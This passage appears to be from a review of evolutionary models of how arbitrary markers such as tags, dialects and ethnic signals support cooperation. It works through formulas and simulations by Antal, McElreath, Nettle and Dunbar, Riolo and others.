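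Without selection, the population forms a cluster that wanders along the number line. The cluster's standard deviation is √(2Nv), so 100 individuals with v = 0.25 typically spread over about seven steps on either side of the average, and any two have the same number about 7 per cent of the time. Those who share a number tend to have a recent common ancestor and so tend to behave alike, which is why the marker predicts behaviour even though no gene links the two.

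Three probabilities measure how good that prediction is. Let z be the probability that two random individuals share a marker, and g the probability that they share both marker and behaviour. Let h be the probability that two individuals share a marker while a third behaves like the first of them. Weak selection favours cooperators if

bg − cz > (b − c)h.

The term in h corrects for the fact that everyone competes with the whole population, not only with those who share a marker. In a large population where behaviour seldom mutates and markers often do, z = 1/√(8Nv), g = z(1 − Nu/2) and h = z(1 − Nu(2 + √3)/4). Substituting these gives

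b/c > 1 + 2/√3 ≈ 2.15.

The mutation rates cancel because this is the limit most favourable to cooperators. Away from it, frequent changes of behaviour raise the required b/c, since they put defectors into clusters of cooperators. With v = 1/2 and, on average, one individual in the population redrawing its behaviour every two generations, the requirement is 2.57, and simulations agreed with the formula. Rare changes of marker raise it more, in proportion to 1/(Nv) as v falls, because cooperators and defectors share the same few markers for long periods. Antal and colleagues also considered markers that combine many independent dimensions, such as accent, dress and manners. In the limit of infinitely many dimensions, any b larger than c is enough.

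The result differs from Traulsen and Nowak's figure of 201 because of how varied the population is when defectors take over. If mutation is very rare, all the defectors have the same marker, and only a double mutation produces a cooperator with a different one. If markers change all the time, the defectors already have many different markers, so one of them can become a cooperator by changing its behaviour alone, and few others can exploit it. Spatial structure and frequent marker mutation both maintain this variety.

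"Favoured" here means cooperators make up more than half of the population on average. Under weak selection they may be only slightly over half, and the formula doesn't show how common they become when payoffs matter a lot.

### When recognition is blurred

*The evolution of cooperation under imperfect phenotypic recognition*, by the mathematician Dhaker Kroumi (July 2026), relaxes the requirement that markers match exactly. A cooperator helps a partner with probability e^(−αd), where d is the total number of steps between their markers across all dimensions and α measures how sharply the cooperator discriminates. With α = 1, it always helps an exact match, and it helps a partner one step away 37 per cent of the time and a partner two steps away 14 per cent of the time. Defectors never help.

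In this model, blurring extends help to partners further away, and this always raises the b/c that cooperators need. Those partners share a more distant ancestor with the cooperator and are more likely to be defectors, so helping them costs more than the extra cooperation brings back. As α approaches zero, cooperators help everyone equally and no b/c is high enough.

The size of the penalty for blurred recognition depends on how fast markers change. With very many marker dimensions, α enters the formula only through the product (1 − e^(−α)) × Nv, where v is the total probability that an offspring's marker changes. Blurred recognition therefore has exactly the same effect as slower marker mutation. With α = 1, the population behaves as if its markers changed at 63 per cent of their real rate. If the population has one behavioural mutation and three marker mutations per generation, the required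 b/c is 1.55 with exact matching, 1.89 with α = 1 and 2.47 with α = 0.5. The penalty disappears when markers change extremely often. The required b/c then falls to 1 in two or more dimensions, however sharp recognition is. On a single line it falls to 2.15, the same as with exact matching, if behaviour rarely mutates.

These results depend on an unlimited supply of markers. Kroumi (2026), in *Phenotypic Assortment and the Evolution of Cooperation in Finite Periodic Phenotype Spaces*, replaced the endless line with a circle of L positions, or several such circles. The required b/c is then lowest at an intermediate rate of marker change and goes to infinity at both extremes. When markers change too fast, lineages keep moving round a small circle and unrelated individuals often land on the same marker, so sharing it no longer indicates common ancestry.

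With only two markers, exact matching and very rare changes of behaviour, the formula's requirement is lowest, at about 7.2, when there is slightly less than one marker mutation per generation. It rises to about 19 at one mutation every ten generations and about 24 at ten per generation. In Traulsen and Nowak's cultural model, the requirement with two markers is only 3, because a defector can become a cooperator under the other marker in a single step. Changing markers faster than the mimics therefore helps only while there are unused markers.

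Cooperators can also make themselves harder for defectors to follow by displaying less. Wu and colleagues let each player show up to 20 traits and deducted payoff for each one shown. Two players interacted with a probability proportional to the number of shown traits they had in common. When the deduction was close to zero, defectors showed many traits, matched nearly everyone and were more common than cooperators. At 0.10 per trait the two types were about equally common, and at higher deductions cooperators were more common. The successful cooperators showed very few traits. They seldom interacted, even with each other, but a defector had to guess which traits they had chosen and lost payoff for every extra trait it showed to cover more guesses. A fixed deduction for sending a signal deters honest senders before it deters mimics, whereas a deduction per trait falls most heavily on mimics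 who try to copy several groups at once.

### Learning what a marker means

All of these models build in a preference for one's own marker. Players may help their own kind or nobody, but they cannot help only bearers of a different marker. *Tag-based indirect reciprocity by incomplete social information* (Masuda and Ohtsuki, 2006) offers a way to drop that assumption by letting players observe how others behave. This is a form of indirect reciprocity, in which people help those who are known to help others.

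The outcome depends on how much players see of each other's behaviour. If they see none of it, defectors win. If they see all of it, cooperation prevails, and players don't need markers because they can judge each partner directly. If they see only part of it, they favour their own group by helping partners who share their marker.

In the donation game, partial observation is enough to restrain a mimic. Suppose everyone with a given marker helps fellow bearers unless they know them to be defectors, and a player knows a partner's behaviour with probability q. A rare mimic gets help only from players who don't know it defects, so it earns (1 − q)b per encounter, while the cooperators earn b − c. The mimic does worse if q > c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, people need to recognise a defector in just over a third of encounters and can rely on the marker in the rest. These cooperators, unlike those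 in Traulsen and Nowak's model, don't need to abandon a marker when somebody copies it.

Reputation can also belong to a whole group. *Ingroup favoritism and intergroup cooperation under indirect reciprocity based on group reputation* (2012) assumes that players judge each member of another group by the group's reputation. This is closer to how people learn what to expect from an accent. The model accounts for favouritism towards one's own group without any built-in liking for its marker. Group reputation also weakens the check on mimics among strangers, because a defector who cheats an outsider damages the whole group's reputation and bears only a small part of the loss. The group's own members can still keep track of one another individually.

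### Repeated meetings

Apart from the work on reputation, all of these models use one-shot help. A player may meet the same partner again, but its behaviour doesn't depend on what happened between them before. Antal and colleagues, however, derived a condition for any game with two strategies, using a line of markers and the same favourable mutation rates:

(R − P)(1 + √3) > T − S.

In a single round with Axelrod's payoffs, the left side is 5.46 and the right side is 5, so cooperation is narrowly favoured even without repetition.

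Suppose each pairing lasts n rounds, and cooperators play tit-for-tat with partners who share their marker and defect against everyone else. Mutual cooperation now yields n(b − c) instead of b − c, while a defector still exploits a cooperator only once. The condition becomes n(b − c)(1 + √3) > b + c. Without markers, the corresponding condition for tit-for-tat against constant defection is n(b − c) > b + c.

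| Rounds per pairing | b/c needed without markers | b/c needed with markers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No value is enough | 2.15 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.45 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.08 |

The marker has the same effect on the threshold as making every pairing 2.7 times as long. This matters a lot when pairs meet two or three times, but very little when they meet 200 times.

Repetition also makes the supply of new markers less important. With separate genes and ten marker bits, Traulsen and Nowak's condition requires b/c above 201 for a single encounter. The same calculation with tit-for-tat over two rounds lowers the threshold to 2.96. Almost all of that reduction comes from the second round, since the threshold for tit-for-tat without any marker is 3.

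These figures assume that players use only tit-for-tat or constant defection. If both players know how many rounds there will be, a mimic can play tit-for-tat until the last round, then defect and earn c more per pairing than the cooperators. Such mimics will spread, and cooperation will again depend on new markers, though at first the mimics defect in only one round in n. If nobody knows which round is the last, and the chance of another round is greater than c/b, a mimic gains nothing by defecting against tit-for-tat.

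## Theory: markers that show which norm a person follows

People use handshakes, green beards and changing colours to find partners who will help them, so a mimic gains by displaying the same marker. A rival account starts from the fact that groups often have different norms, for example about how to greet a stranger or divide an inheritance, and that dealings go better between people who follow the same ones. People can't see a stranger's norms in advance, but they notice dress and accent at once. If a marker shows which norm a person follows, someone who fakes it mostly meets unsuitable partners, and so has no reason to do so.

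In *Shared Norms and the Evolution of Ethnic Markers*, McElreath, Boyd and Richerson (2003) showed how an arbitrary marker could come to indicate which norm a person follows without anyone intending it.

### A payoff for matching

Their population consists of several large groups. Everyone follows one of two norms, 1 or 0, and in each period meets one other member of their own group. A person earns 1 + d if the partner follows the same norm and 1 otherwise. With d = 0.5, the payoffs are 1.5 and 1. This is a coordination game, in which each player does best by doing what the other does.

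Everyone also has a visible marker, which again is either 1 or 0. With probability e a person meets a random member of the group, and otherwise meets somebody with the same marker. Markers therefore don't affect who meets whom when e is 1, and people meet only those who share their marker when e is 0.

People then copy the norms and markers of others, and the chance that they copy a given person is proportional to that person's payoff relative to the group average. Migration replaces a share m of each group with people from neighbouring groups. Recombination, in which somebody takes a marker from one person and a norm from another, weakens the link between markers and norms at a rate r (a different quantity from the r in rb > c).

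Let p be the share of a group that follows norm 1, and let R be the correlation between norm and marker within the group. Imitation changes p in each period by

d × p(1 − p) × (2p − 1) × [1 − (1 − e)R²].

The term 2p − 1 is positive when norm 1 has a majority and negative when it doesn't, so the more common norm gains. With d = 0.5, p = 0.6 and no correlation, norm 1 gains 2.4 percentage points in a period. The expression in square brackets reflects how much markers protect the minority. If R² is 0.9 and e is 0.25, the gain falls to 0.8 points, because most followers of the rarer norm find one another by their marker and lose little from being in the minority.

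The marker spreads only if it is linked to a norm that is spreading, so the model has to explain how the link begins.

### How mixing creates the link

The link between norm and marker comes from migration. Suppose that in one group 90 per cent of people follow norm 1 and 90 per cent wear marker 1, while in another group both figures are 10 per cent. Suppose also that norm and marker are independent within each group, so their covariance there is zero. The table gives the percentage of people with each combination, before and after the two groups mix completely.

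| | Norm 1, marker 1 | Norm 1, marker 0 | Norm 0, marker 1 | Norm 0, marker 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Second group | 1 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| After full mixing | 41 | 9 | 9 | 41 |

After mixing, 82 per cent of people carry a matching pair, the same share as within each group before. Within a group, though, the marker did not help predict a person's norm. In the first group, 90 per cent of people followed norm 1, whichever marker they wore. In the mixed population, half the people follow each norm, so a guess that ignores the marker is right half the time, while a guess based on it is right 82 per cent of the time. The covariance between marker and norm has risen from 0 within each group to 0.16.

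Less migration has the same effect, but more slowly. When the migration rate m is small, the covariance between norm and marker in a group rises each period by about m times the product of two differences between the group and its neighbours, one in the norm and one in the marker. The covariance rises even if both differences are slight, as long as neither is zero.

Once a marker is linked to a norm, imitation strengthens the link. In the mixed population, suppose d is 0.5 and people meet only those with their own marker. People who follow norm 1 then have an average payoff of 1.41 if they wear marker 1 and 1.09 if they wear marker 0. Others therefore copy the matching combinations more often. In each group, the more common norm and its marker spread. The groups grow further apart, so the next migrants bring in a stronger link than the previous ones did.

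In one simulation, McElreath and colleagues started two groups with norm 1 at 55 per cent in the first and 45 per cent in the second. Most people in both groups had the same marker, 80 per cent in the first and 70 per cent in the second. With m = 0.025, e = 0.25 and r = 0.1, this ten-point difference in marker frequency was enough to start a process that left the groups with different norms, each associated with a different marker.

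### Where marked groups form

The full equations are too complicated to solve, so McElreath and colleagues ran 100 simulations for each setting, varying some parameters while holding the others at m = 0.01, e = 0.3, r = 0.01 and d = 0.5. Marked groups failed to form when migration was too strong relative to the benefits of matching, because one norm took over everywhere. They also failed to form when recombination was too strong, or when people met too often without regard to markers. In those cases the groups kept different norms, but the markers didn't come to distinguish them. Stable differences in markers never arose without differences in norms.

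Adding more groups made marked groups more likely to form from random starting points, because with only two, both often began with the same majority norm. Separate groups were necessary only at the start. In a run with e = 0 and r = 0, migration blended the two groups until their compositions were identical, but both types persisted, each interacting only with its own kind. This is possible because the expression in square brackets in the equation for p is zero when R² is 1 and e is 0, so the minority is no longer at a disadvantage. The mixture is stable only if e and r are both very small. Natural selection might reduce both by favouring people who prefer similar partners and copy traits together.

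Markers were most informative at borders. In a ring of ten groups, each exchanging migrants with its neighbours, two regions formed with different norms and markers. Norm and marker had little or no correlation deep inside either region, because nearly everyone there shared the same norm and marker. The correlation was substantial in the groups between the two regions, where migrants from both met. The model therefore predicts that ethnic differences will be sharper at a boundary than in the middle of a territory.

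Marked groups formed regularly even when one norm had considerably higher payoffs than the other, because a better norm can fail to spread if it starts too rare. In a simple case from the Cultural Evolution Society's *Unit 5*, followers of the better norm gain d when they meet each other and lose h when they meet anyone else, so the norm spreads only if its share exceeds h/(d + h). With d = 1 and h = 0.5, the threshold is one third.

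This result depends on how people learn. *Ethnic markers and the emergence of group-specific norms* (Ozaita, Baronchelli and Sánchez, 2020) keeps the same payoffs but replaces imitation with reinforcement learning. Each of 500 agents repeats actions whose payoffs exceed its aspiration and avoids those whose payoffs fall short. Agents can't change their markers, but they can treat partners who share their marker differently from those who don't. When the two norms have equal payoffs and aspirations are moderate, the agents learn one convention for each kind of partner and almost always coordinate. When one norm has a higher payoff, they all adopt it and markers become irrelevant, because the larger payoff reinforces that choice more strongly. If people learn mostly from their own experience, markers should therefore mainly distinguish norms with similar payoffs.

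Both models also fix how often members of different groups meet. *Interethnic Interaction, Strategic Bargaining Power, and the Dynamics of Cultural Norms*, a field study in an Amazonian population, criticises models of this kind because people choose whether to deal with outsiders. People who expect to profit from trade with another group may learn its norms instead of avoiding anyone who looks different.

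### Why punishment matters

McElreath and colleagues present their account as an alternative to the idea that ethnic markers let people direct altruism to their own group. They raise the familiar objection that mimics spread as soon as anything separates the marker from the altruism. In the coordination game, a person who displays the wrong marker loses d more often, so both parties gain by showing honestly which norm they follow.

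The objection rules out a permanent marker of altruism, but not the models in which altruists keep moving to new markers. Those models need a steady supply of new markers, though, and a language or style of dress that lasts for generations looks more like the marker of a norm.

Yet people often cooperate within ethnic groups, and McElreath and colleagues explain this by punishment. Suppose two groups play the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, and members of the first fine defectors 2 points per encounter while members of the second fine nobody. In the first group, where everyone cooperates, a cooperator earns 2 and a defector 3 − 2 = 1. In the second, where everyone defects, a defector earns 0 and a cooperator −1. Members of each group do best by following their own group's norm, so the dilemma has become a coordination game, and a marker can show which norm a person follows. A defector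 who wears the first group's marker earns 1, less than the 2 an honest member earns. In this account cooperation depends on punishment, and "the markers themselves do not stabilize the cooperation".

The argument requires someone to punish defectors. Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out that if punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff, people who cooperate but leave the punishing to others do better than those who punish. An earlier model by Boyd and Richerson dealt with this by having punishers also punish cooperators who fail to punish, which *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* calls a questionable assumption about real people. Punishers must also find out who defected, and they would miss covert mimics like those Goodman simulated.

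Punishment on these terms can stabilise any behaviour, as the review *Punishment* notes, so it doesn't explain why groups should enforce cooperation in particular. McElreath and colleagues suggest that competition between groups spreads the norms that help a group survive and expand. The wide range of enforceable norms helps their account of markers, because it gives groups more ways to differ.

### Two hundred rounds as a coordination game

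Repeating a Prisoner's Dilemma can turn it into a coordination game without any outside punisher. Axelrod's payoffs show this when their totals over 200 rounds are treated as the payoffs of a single game.

| | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 600 | 199 |
| Always defect | 204 | 200 |

Each strategy is the best reply to itself, as each norm is in the matching game. A defector who fakes the marker of a group of tit-for-tat players gets 204 points from each of them, while an honest member gets 600. Compared with an honest member, the defector gains 2 points in the first round and loses 2 in each of the other 199.

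How much a mimic can gain therefore depends on how long each pairing lasts. Over n rounds, two honest players earn 3n each, while an unconditional defector who fakes the marker and meets an honest player earns n + 4. The defector earns more than an honest player would in a single round (5 against 3), the same over two rounds (6), and less from the third round on (7 against 9 after three rounds, 14 against 30 after ten).

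Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, describes this transformation using a story from Rousseau. Two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone, so hunting stag is best if the other hunter does the same and worst otherwise. Skyrms takes a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 and a 60 per cent chance of another round after each one. Players either always defect or use the grim trigger strategy, which cooperates until the other player defects and then always defects. Two trigger players expect a total of 7.5 each, and two defectors expect 5 each. If a trigger player meets a defector, the trigger player expects 4 and the defector 7. Repetition therefore removes the temptation to defect against a trigger player, but cooperation still depends on each player trusting the other to use the trigger strategy.

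A marker can help solve that problem. In Skyrms's game, the trigger strategy does better than defecting only if the probability that the partner also uses it is above two thirds. A player who thinks the two types are equally likely expects 5.75 from the trigger strategy and 6 from defecting, so should defect. If a marker raises the probability to 82 per cent, as in the mixing example, the player expects 6.87 from the trigger strategy and 6.64 from defecting, so should cooperate. Over 200 rounds, the threshold is so low that a player hardly needs the marker.

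The repeated dilemma still differs from the game of matching norms in that a committed defector prefers a partner who trusts it. It earns 204 points from a tit-for-tat player and 200 from another defector. Defectors therefore gain a little by wearing the cooperators' marker, though they would gain far more by cooperating. A mimic that defects only in a known last round earns even more, 602 points. Repetition reduces the reward for faking from 2 points in every round to 2 points in 200 rounds, but doesn't remove it.

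Players can also cooperate in a repeated game in more than one way. *Four levers of reciprocity across human societies* stresses that repetition makes many outcomes stable, so people have to choose among them. The online essay *Most Prisoner’s Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems* adds that players with incompatible demands can end up in permanent mutual defection even though both were willing to cooperate.

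Suppose one group's norm is to cooperate in every round and another's is to take turns at defecting, and that members of both groups defect for good once a partner breaks their norm. Over 200 rounds with Axelrod's payoffs, two steady cooperators score 600 each and two turn-takers score 500 each. If a steady cooperator meets a turn-taker who defects first, each exploits the other once and then both defect to the end, scoring 203 each. A turn-taker who wore the other group's marker would therefore score 203 instead of the 500 it could get within its own group. In this case, a marker of the kind that McElreath and colleagues describe is useful to both groups, and neither gains by faking the other's.

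### Cheats who move on

The total of 204 applies when the mimic stays with one partner. A mimic who meets 200 different tit-for-tat players for one round each earns 5 points from each, or 1,000 in all. Nettle and Dunbar (1997), in *Social Markers and the Evolution of Reciprocal Exchange*, simulated this kind of free rider and asked whether dialects could stop it.

The simulation placed 100 organisms along a line. Each could meet up to 40 others, and met near ones more often than distant ones. At each meeting an organism could give a gift that cost it 1 unit of wealth and was worth 2 to the recipient. Every organism remembered only its last few meetings, normally five. The wealthiest had offspring and the poorest died.

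In the first contest, which had no dialects, simple cooperators gave to everybody except those they remembered as failing to give back. When memory covered five meetings, five cheats, who never gave, always displaced 95 of these cooperators. The cheats did much worse when memory covered more than 11 meetings, and they died out when it covered 20 or more. Reciprocity worked as long as the organisms could keep track of who had cheated them.

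Nettle and Dunbar then gave each organism a dialect, a string of six numbers. A type called POLYGLOT gave only to those whose strings matched its own in at least five places. It adopted the dialect of anyone who gave it something, and at each exchange it had a 1 per cent chance of changing one of its numbers at random. Local dialects formed by themselves, and neighbours could end up in different dialect groups that never exchanged gifts. If generations were at least 1,000 cycles long, cheats could not invade, although they did very well early in each generation, before the dialects diverged. Five POLYGLOTs usually could not invade a population of cheats, because they met too rarely to build a dialect. They succeeded if they could live close together until there were about 30 to 55 of them, depending on the length of a generation.

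The last type, MIMIC, never gave but adopted the dialect of anyone who gave to it. Five MIMICs always displaced the POLYGLOTs when dialects changed at the usual rate of 1 per cent. McElreath and colleagues would expect this outcome, and they name Nettle and Dunbar's paper among those that rely on the mistaken intuition about altruism. The mimics failed when the rate of change was about 50 per cent, because a POLYGLOT refused a mimic for as long as it remembered their last encounter. By the time it forgot, its own dialect had changed.

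That solution belongs with the models of changing markers, but it requires dialects to change far faster than a spoken language could. A POLYGLOT would have to alter a sixth of its dialect in every second exchange. Nettle and Dunbar make a better argument in their discussion, that speech is relatively hard to fake. Their simulation leaves this out, since a MIMIC acquires a perfect dialect from a single gift. If mimics learned slowly or kept a foreign accent, a much lower rate of change would probably be enough, but Nettle and Dunbar did not simulate this.

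### Who takes the trouble to signal

If signalling has a cost, some groups may need markers more than others. *Signals of belonging* (Macanovic, Tsvetkova and colleagues, 2024) studies this in a trust game with players from two groups. A truster decides whether to trust a trustee, who may have paid a cost c to display a sign of group membership. If the truster refuses, both get 20. A trustee who abuses the trust earns 35 and leaves the truster with 5. Honouring it earns the trustee 40 if the two are from the same group and 30 if they are not.

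With these payoffs there are no free riders within the group, because a fellow member always gains by being honest. Like the marker of a norm, the signal only has to show what kind of partner someone is. In the main version, outsiders can neither fake nor recognise it.

Without signals, trusting everyone is worthwhile if fellow members make up more than 43 per cent of a player's encounters. Below that level, trusters trust nobody, so one who begins to trust only those who signal loses nothing, even if hardly anybody signals yet. Above it, trusters already trust everybody, and one who starts to insist on the signal turns away every fellow member who doesn't send it. Insisting is worthwhile only once enough members signal, which means half of them if 60 per cent of encounters are within the group, and 92 per cent if 90 per cent are. Signalling, in turn, is worthwhile for trustees only if enough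 trusters respond to it. With c = 3 and 30 per cent of encounters within the group, half the trusters must respond.

Macanovic and colleagues tested this reasoning in simulations of 500 agents over 20,000 steps, starting with no signals. Agents copied more successful members of their own group and occasionally changed a trait at random. When random changes were fairly frequent, minorities usually developed costly signals and majorities usually did not. When they were ten times rarer, the outcome depended much more on chance. In a minority of 30 per cent with c = 3, the norm spread in only 5 of 20 runs.

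Costless signals arose in minorities and in some majorities, but made the minorities worse off on balance. Once the majority trusted only those who gave its own signal, members of the minority could no longer exploit the trust it had once given everyone, and they lost more from this than they gained from trusting one another.

When Macanovic and colleagues let players send the other group's signal, faking was worthwhile only for a rather small minority facing a large majority that already used signals. Even then, the majority could keep its norm despite the losses. Letting outsiders recognise a signal and distrust its bearers did more harm to small minorities, which then developed signals less often.

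Majorities also neglect signals when no group wants to exploit another. *The evolution of identity signals for co-ordination in diverse societies* (Gabriel, Bell and Smaldino, 2026) models groups that prefer different greetings. Two people earn nothing if their greetings differ. If they use the same greeting, whoever prefers it earns more. Unlike in McElreath and colleagues' model, people meet at random and use the marker only to decide how to act. Without signals, often either the whole population adopted the larger group's greeting, or each group kept its own and failed to coordinate with the other. With free signals, members of each group usually used their own greeting among themselves and a single shared greeting, most often the larger group's, when the groups met.

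When sending and attending to signals reduced payoffs, larger groups and those least willing to adapt tended to ignore signals and use their own greeting with everyone. The smaller groups sent signals, watched for them and switched greetings to suit their partners. This arrangement can produce the highest total payoff while leaving the minority with less, because it does most of the adapting. A larger group sometimes ignored signals even when this meant fewer successful encounters. In one common outcome of a simulation with three groups, two always used their own greetings and so failed to coordinate whenever they met each other.

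## Simulations in which agents see each other's markers

In 1993 the computer scientist John Holland suggested that a meaningless marker could acquire meaning through evolution. If agents prefer to deal with others who carry the same marker, its carriers come to share ancestors and habits, and the marker begins to predict how they behave. Holland thought this could help tit-for-tat spread, since tit-for-tat players do well only if they meet one another often enough. Researchers then tested the idea in computer simulations.

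### Choosing a partner by its marker

Riolo (1997) tested the idea in a very short repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent's marker was a number between 0 and 1, and agents favoured partners with similar numbers. An agent's strategy consisted of its probabilities of cooperating in the first round, after the partner had cooperated, and after the partner had defected. Looking for a suitable partner lowered an agent's payoff.

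Each game lasted four rounds, which makes it hard for reciprocity to get started. With Axelrod's payoffs, two tit-for-tat players earn 12 points each over four rounds, and two defectors earn 4 each. When a defector meets a tit-for-tat player, the defector earns 8 and the other earns 3. If players meet at random, tit-for-tat does better than constant defection only when more than a fifth of the population uses it. In a 200-round game, the threshold is one player in 397.

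In Riolo's simulations, markers raised cooperation significantly over a fairly broad range of conditions. Reciprocity emerged sooner, and defectors found it harder to invade. Even one or two looks at possible partners made a large difference.

In *Stabilization of Tag-Mediated Interaction by Sexual Reproduction in an Evolutionary Agent System*, Alkemade, van Bragt and La Poutré (2000) simulated 400 agents with eight possible markers to examine how long such cooperation lasts. Each agent played four rounds with each of ten opponents. Before each game it looked at up to five candidates, losing 0.02 points per look, and accepted the first with its own marker. If none matched, it played a random agent. An agent whose marker is shared by only one in eight of the population finds a match within five looks 49 per cent of the time, and the random agent sometimes matches too, so even small groups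 play mostly among themselves.

When each offspring copied a single parent, apart from mutations, the populations swung between cooperation and defection. In 30 runs of 1,000 generations, the average payoff never stayed above 2.3 points per round for 20 generations in a row. Mimics made up 20 to 30 per cent of the agents.

Alkemade and colleagues then let pairs of parents recombine their markers and strategies. In the least disruptive version, an offspring took everything up to a random point from one parent and the rest from the other. Lasting cooperation emerged in 24 of 30 runs, and after that the average payoff never fell below 2.3 again. Two other versions, which broke up the parents' strategies more, produced lasting cooperation in only eight and five runs.

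This stability is surprising, because recombination separates a marker from the behaviour that goes with it. Mimics made up less than 10 per cent of the recombining populations. Alkemade and colleagues think this could explain the stability, but they do not establish why recombination made mimics scarce. Perhaps a mimic's offspring often inherited cooperative instructions from the other parent. Recombination also delayed cooperation, which took about 250 generations to appear instead of 22, and six of the 30 populations never cooperated. Over the whole run, the average payoff was lower with recombination (1.95) than without it (2.24).

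In another version, four agents play together and each chooses once per round whether to cooperate with the whole group. Without markers, no run produced even a brief spell of cooperation. With markers, as many as 14 of 30 runs ended in lasting cooperation, depending on the kind of recombination. In groups of 16, agents cooperated in only one of ten runs, even when each game lasted ten rounds.

David Hales published a model without repeated play in 2000. Each agent had a string of bits as its marker and a trait that made it cooperate or defect. It played a single round with an agent that had an identical marker, or with a random agent if there was none. Cooperation became common if the markers were long enough.

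Hales and Shutters (2013), in *Cooperation through the Endogenous Evolution of Social Structure*, explain that the marker must mutate much faster than the strategy for cooperation to last. Lengthening the marker achieves this if every bit mutates separately. At one mutation per thousand bits, 3 per cent of offspring receive a changed 32-bit marker, but only 0.1 per cent receive a changed strategy. New groups of cooperators then form faster than defectors arise in the old ones. A group that acquires a defector soon dies out, because the defector's offspring multiply until there is nobody left to exploit. The highest earners at any moment are defectors, but there are few of them. Ten-bit markers helped little in Traulsen and Nowak's formula, where one type fills the population at a time. In Hales's model many groups exist side by side, so a new one can grow while others collapse.

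### Helping anyone who looks similar

In these simulations, the marker has the advantage of influencing who plays whom. In *Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity* (Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod, 2001), agents instead met at random, and the marker affected only whether one agent helped another.

Each of the 100 agents had a marker and a tolerance, both drawn at random between 0 and 1 at the start. In each generation, every agent had usually three chances to help a randomly chosen agent. It helped if their markers differed by no more than its tolerance, so an agent with marker 0.50 and tolerance 0.02 helped any agent whose marker was between 0.48 and 0.52. Helping lowered the donor's payoff by 0.1 and raised the recipient's by 1. Agents rarely met again and remembered nothing, so they could not reciprocate.

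At the end of a generation, each agent compared its score with that of another agent chosen at random, and whichever scored higher left an offspring. The offspring inherited its parent's marker and tolerance. It received a new random marker with probability 0.1, and its tolerance changed by a random amount, typically about 0.01, with probability 0.1. If the change made the tolerance negative, the program reset it to zero.

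Riolo and colleagues ran each setting 30 times for 30,000 generations. With three chances to help and a cost of 0.1, agents helped 73.6 per cent of the time. The left half of the table varies the number of chances, and the right half varies the cost.

| Chances to help per generation (cost 0.1) | Help given | Cost of helping (three chances) | Help given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% | 0.05 | 73.7% |
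| 2 | 4.3% | 0.3 | 73.5% |
| 3 | 73.6% | 0.4 | 60.1% |
| 4 | 76.8% | 0.5 | 24.7% |
| 10 | 79.2% | 0.6 | 2.2% |

Agents need enough meetings to come across others like themselves. With only one or two per generation, similar agents met too rarely for their group to gain an advantage.

The flat stretch between costs of 0.05 and 0.3 follows from the way the program chose parents, so it is not evidence of robustness. An agent gives help at most three times per generation. If each act costs less than a third of a point, all three cost less than the agent gains by receiving help once. Whoever received help more often therefore has the higher score, and the cost of helping only decides ties. The program considered only which score was higher, not by how much, so every cost below a third produces the same ranking and the same course of evolution. At 0.4, three acts of help cost 1.2 points, the ranking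 changes and helping declines.

The need for three chances also depends partly on this rule. When agents instead copied a better-scoring agent with a probability proportional to its lead, they helped 49 per cent of the time with only one chance per generation.

### Tolerance and takeover

The donation rate was an average over a repeating cycle. At the start, agents help in about two thirds of meetings because their tolerances, set at random, are wide. Less tolerant agents receive nearly as much help and give less, so they take over. In the run that Riolo and colleagues describe, the average tolerance had fallen to 0.020 by generation 70, and agents helped only 43 per cent of the time. But by chance, a few agents with low tolerance had nearly the same marker. They helped each other and multiplied, and soon 75 to 80 per cent of the population lay within one another's tolerance.

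Little keeps tolerance low inside such a cluster, because few agents have markers just outside the cluster's range. Average tolerance drifts up from 0.010 when a cluster becomes dominant to 0.027 when it loses its dominance. Suppose the members have marker 0.500 and tolerance 0.027, and a mutant appears with marker 0.515 and tolerance 0.010. The members help the mutant, but it does not help them. If everyone else belongs to the cluster, a member averages 2.7 points per generation and the mutant averages 3.

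The mutant's offspring inherit its marker, so they help one another while continuing to take from the old cluster. Donations drop sharply until the newcomers make up three quarters of the population, then recover. In the run described, this happened in generations 226 and 356. When a cluster first becomes dominant, 79 per cent of its members have exactly the same marker, and ten generations later 97 per cent do. Most members descend from one founder, so the marker identifies kin, as the neighbours' colours did in Jansen and van Baalen's model.

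### Help that agents could not refuse

The biologists Gilbert Roberts and Thomas Sherratt objected in 2002 that the program did not allow real mimics. Tolerance could not fall below zero, so agents with identical markers always helped each other. An agent could exploit others whose markers differed slightly from its own, but it could not have exactly the same marker as a cluster and help nobody. When Roberts and Sherratt let tolerance fall a millionth below zero, so that agents could refuse even those with identical markers, the donation rate dropped to about 1.5 per cent.

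Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod (2002), in *Does similarity breed cooperation?*, conceded that their agents always helped anyone with an identical marker, but did not accept that similarity fails to breed cooperation. They reported that some cooperation also emerged when agents could inherit a separate trait for never helping, though the amount depended on many factors.

Later work suggests that cooperation can survive refusal, but usually not committed cheats. In *Tags and Image Scoring for Robust Cooperation* (Griffiths, 2008), cooperation persisted even though tolerance could fall just below zero, with each agent dealing with a fixed set of 49 others and mutation ten times rarer than in the 2001 model. Griffiths then made some agents cheats, who accepted help but never gave it and whose offspring did the same. When cheats made up 10 per cent of the population, fewer than one interaction in ten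 was cooperative. Griffiths also found that the 2001 mutation rates produced significantly less helping than Riolo and colleagues had reported. Bruce Edmonds and David Hales had found the same discrepancy, and suspected that it came partly from how the original program treated agents with equal scores.

In *A minimal model for tag-based cooperation*, Traulsen and Schuster explained the cycle by reducing the model to two markers, red and blue, and two levels of tolerance. Tolerant agents help everyone, and intolerant agents help only their own colour. Without mutation, the population settles permanently on one colour.

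Suppose everyone is red, the benefit b is 1 and the cost c is 0.1. The reds earn 0.9 per encounter whether or not they are tolerant, because everyone they meet is red. An intolerant blue newcomer receives 1 from every tolerant red and gives nothing, so it can invade once more than 90 per cent of the reds are tolerant. Blue then takes over, and the cycle can repeat only if something makes the blue agents tolerant. When Traulsen and Schuster made 1 per cent of intolerant agents tolerant in each generation, the colours alternated indefinitely unless the cost was very low or exceeded about two thirds of the benefit.

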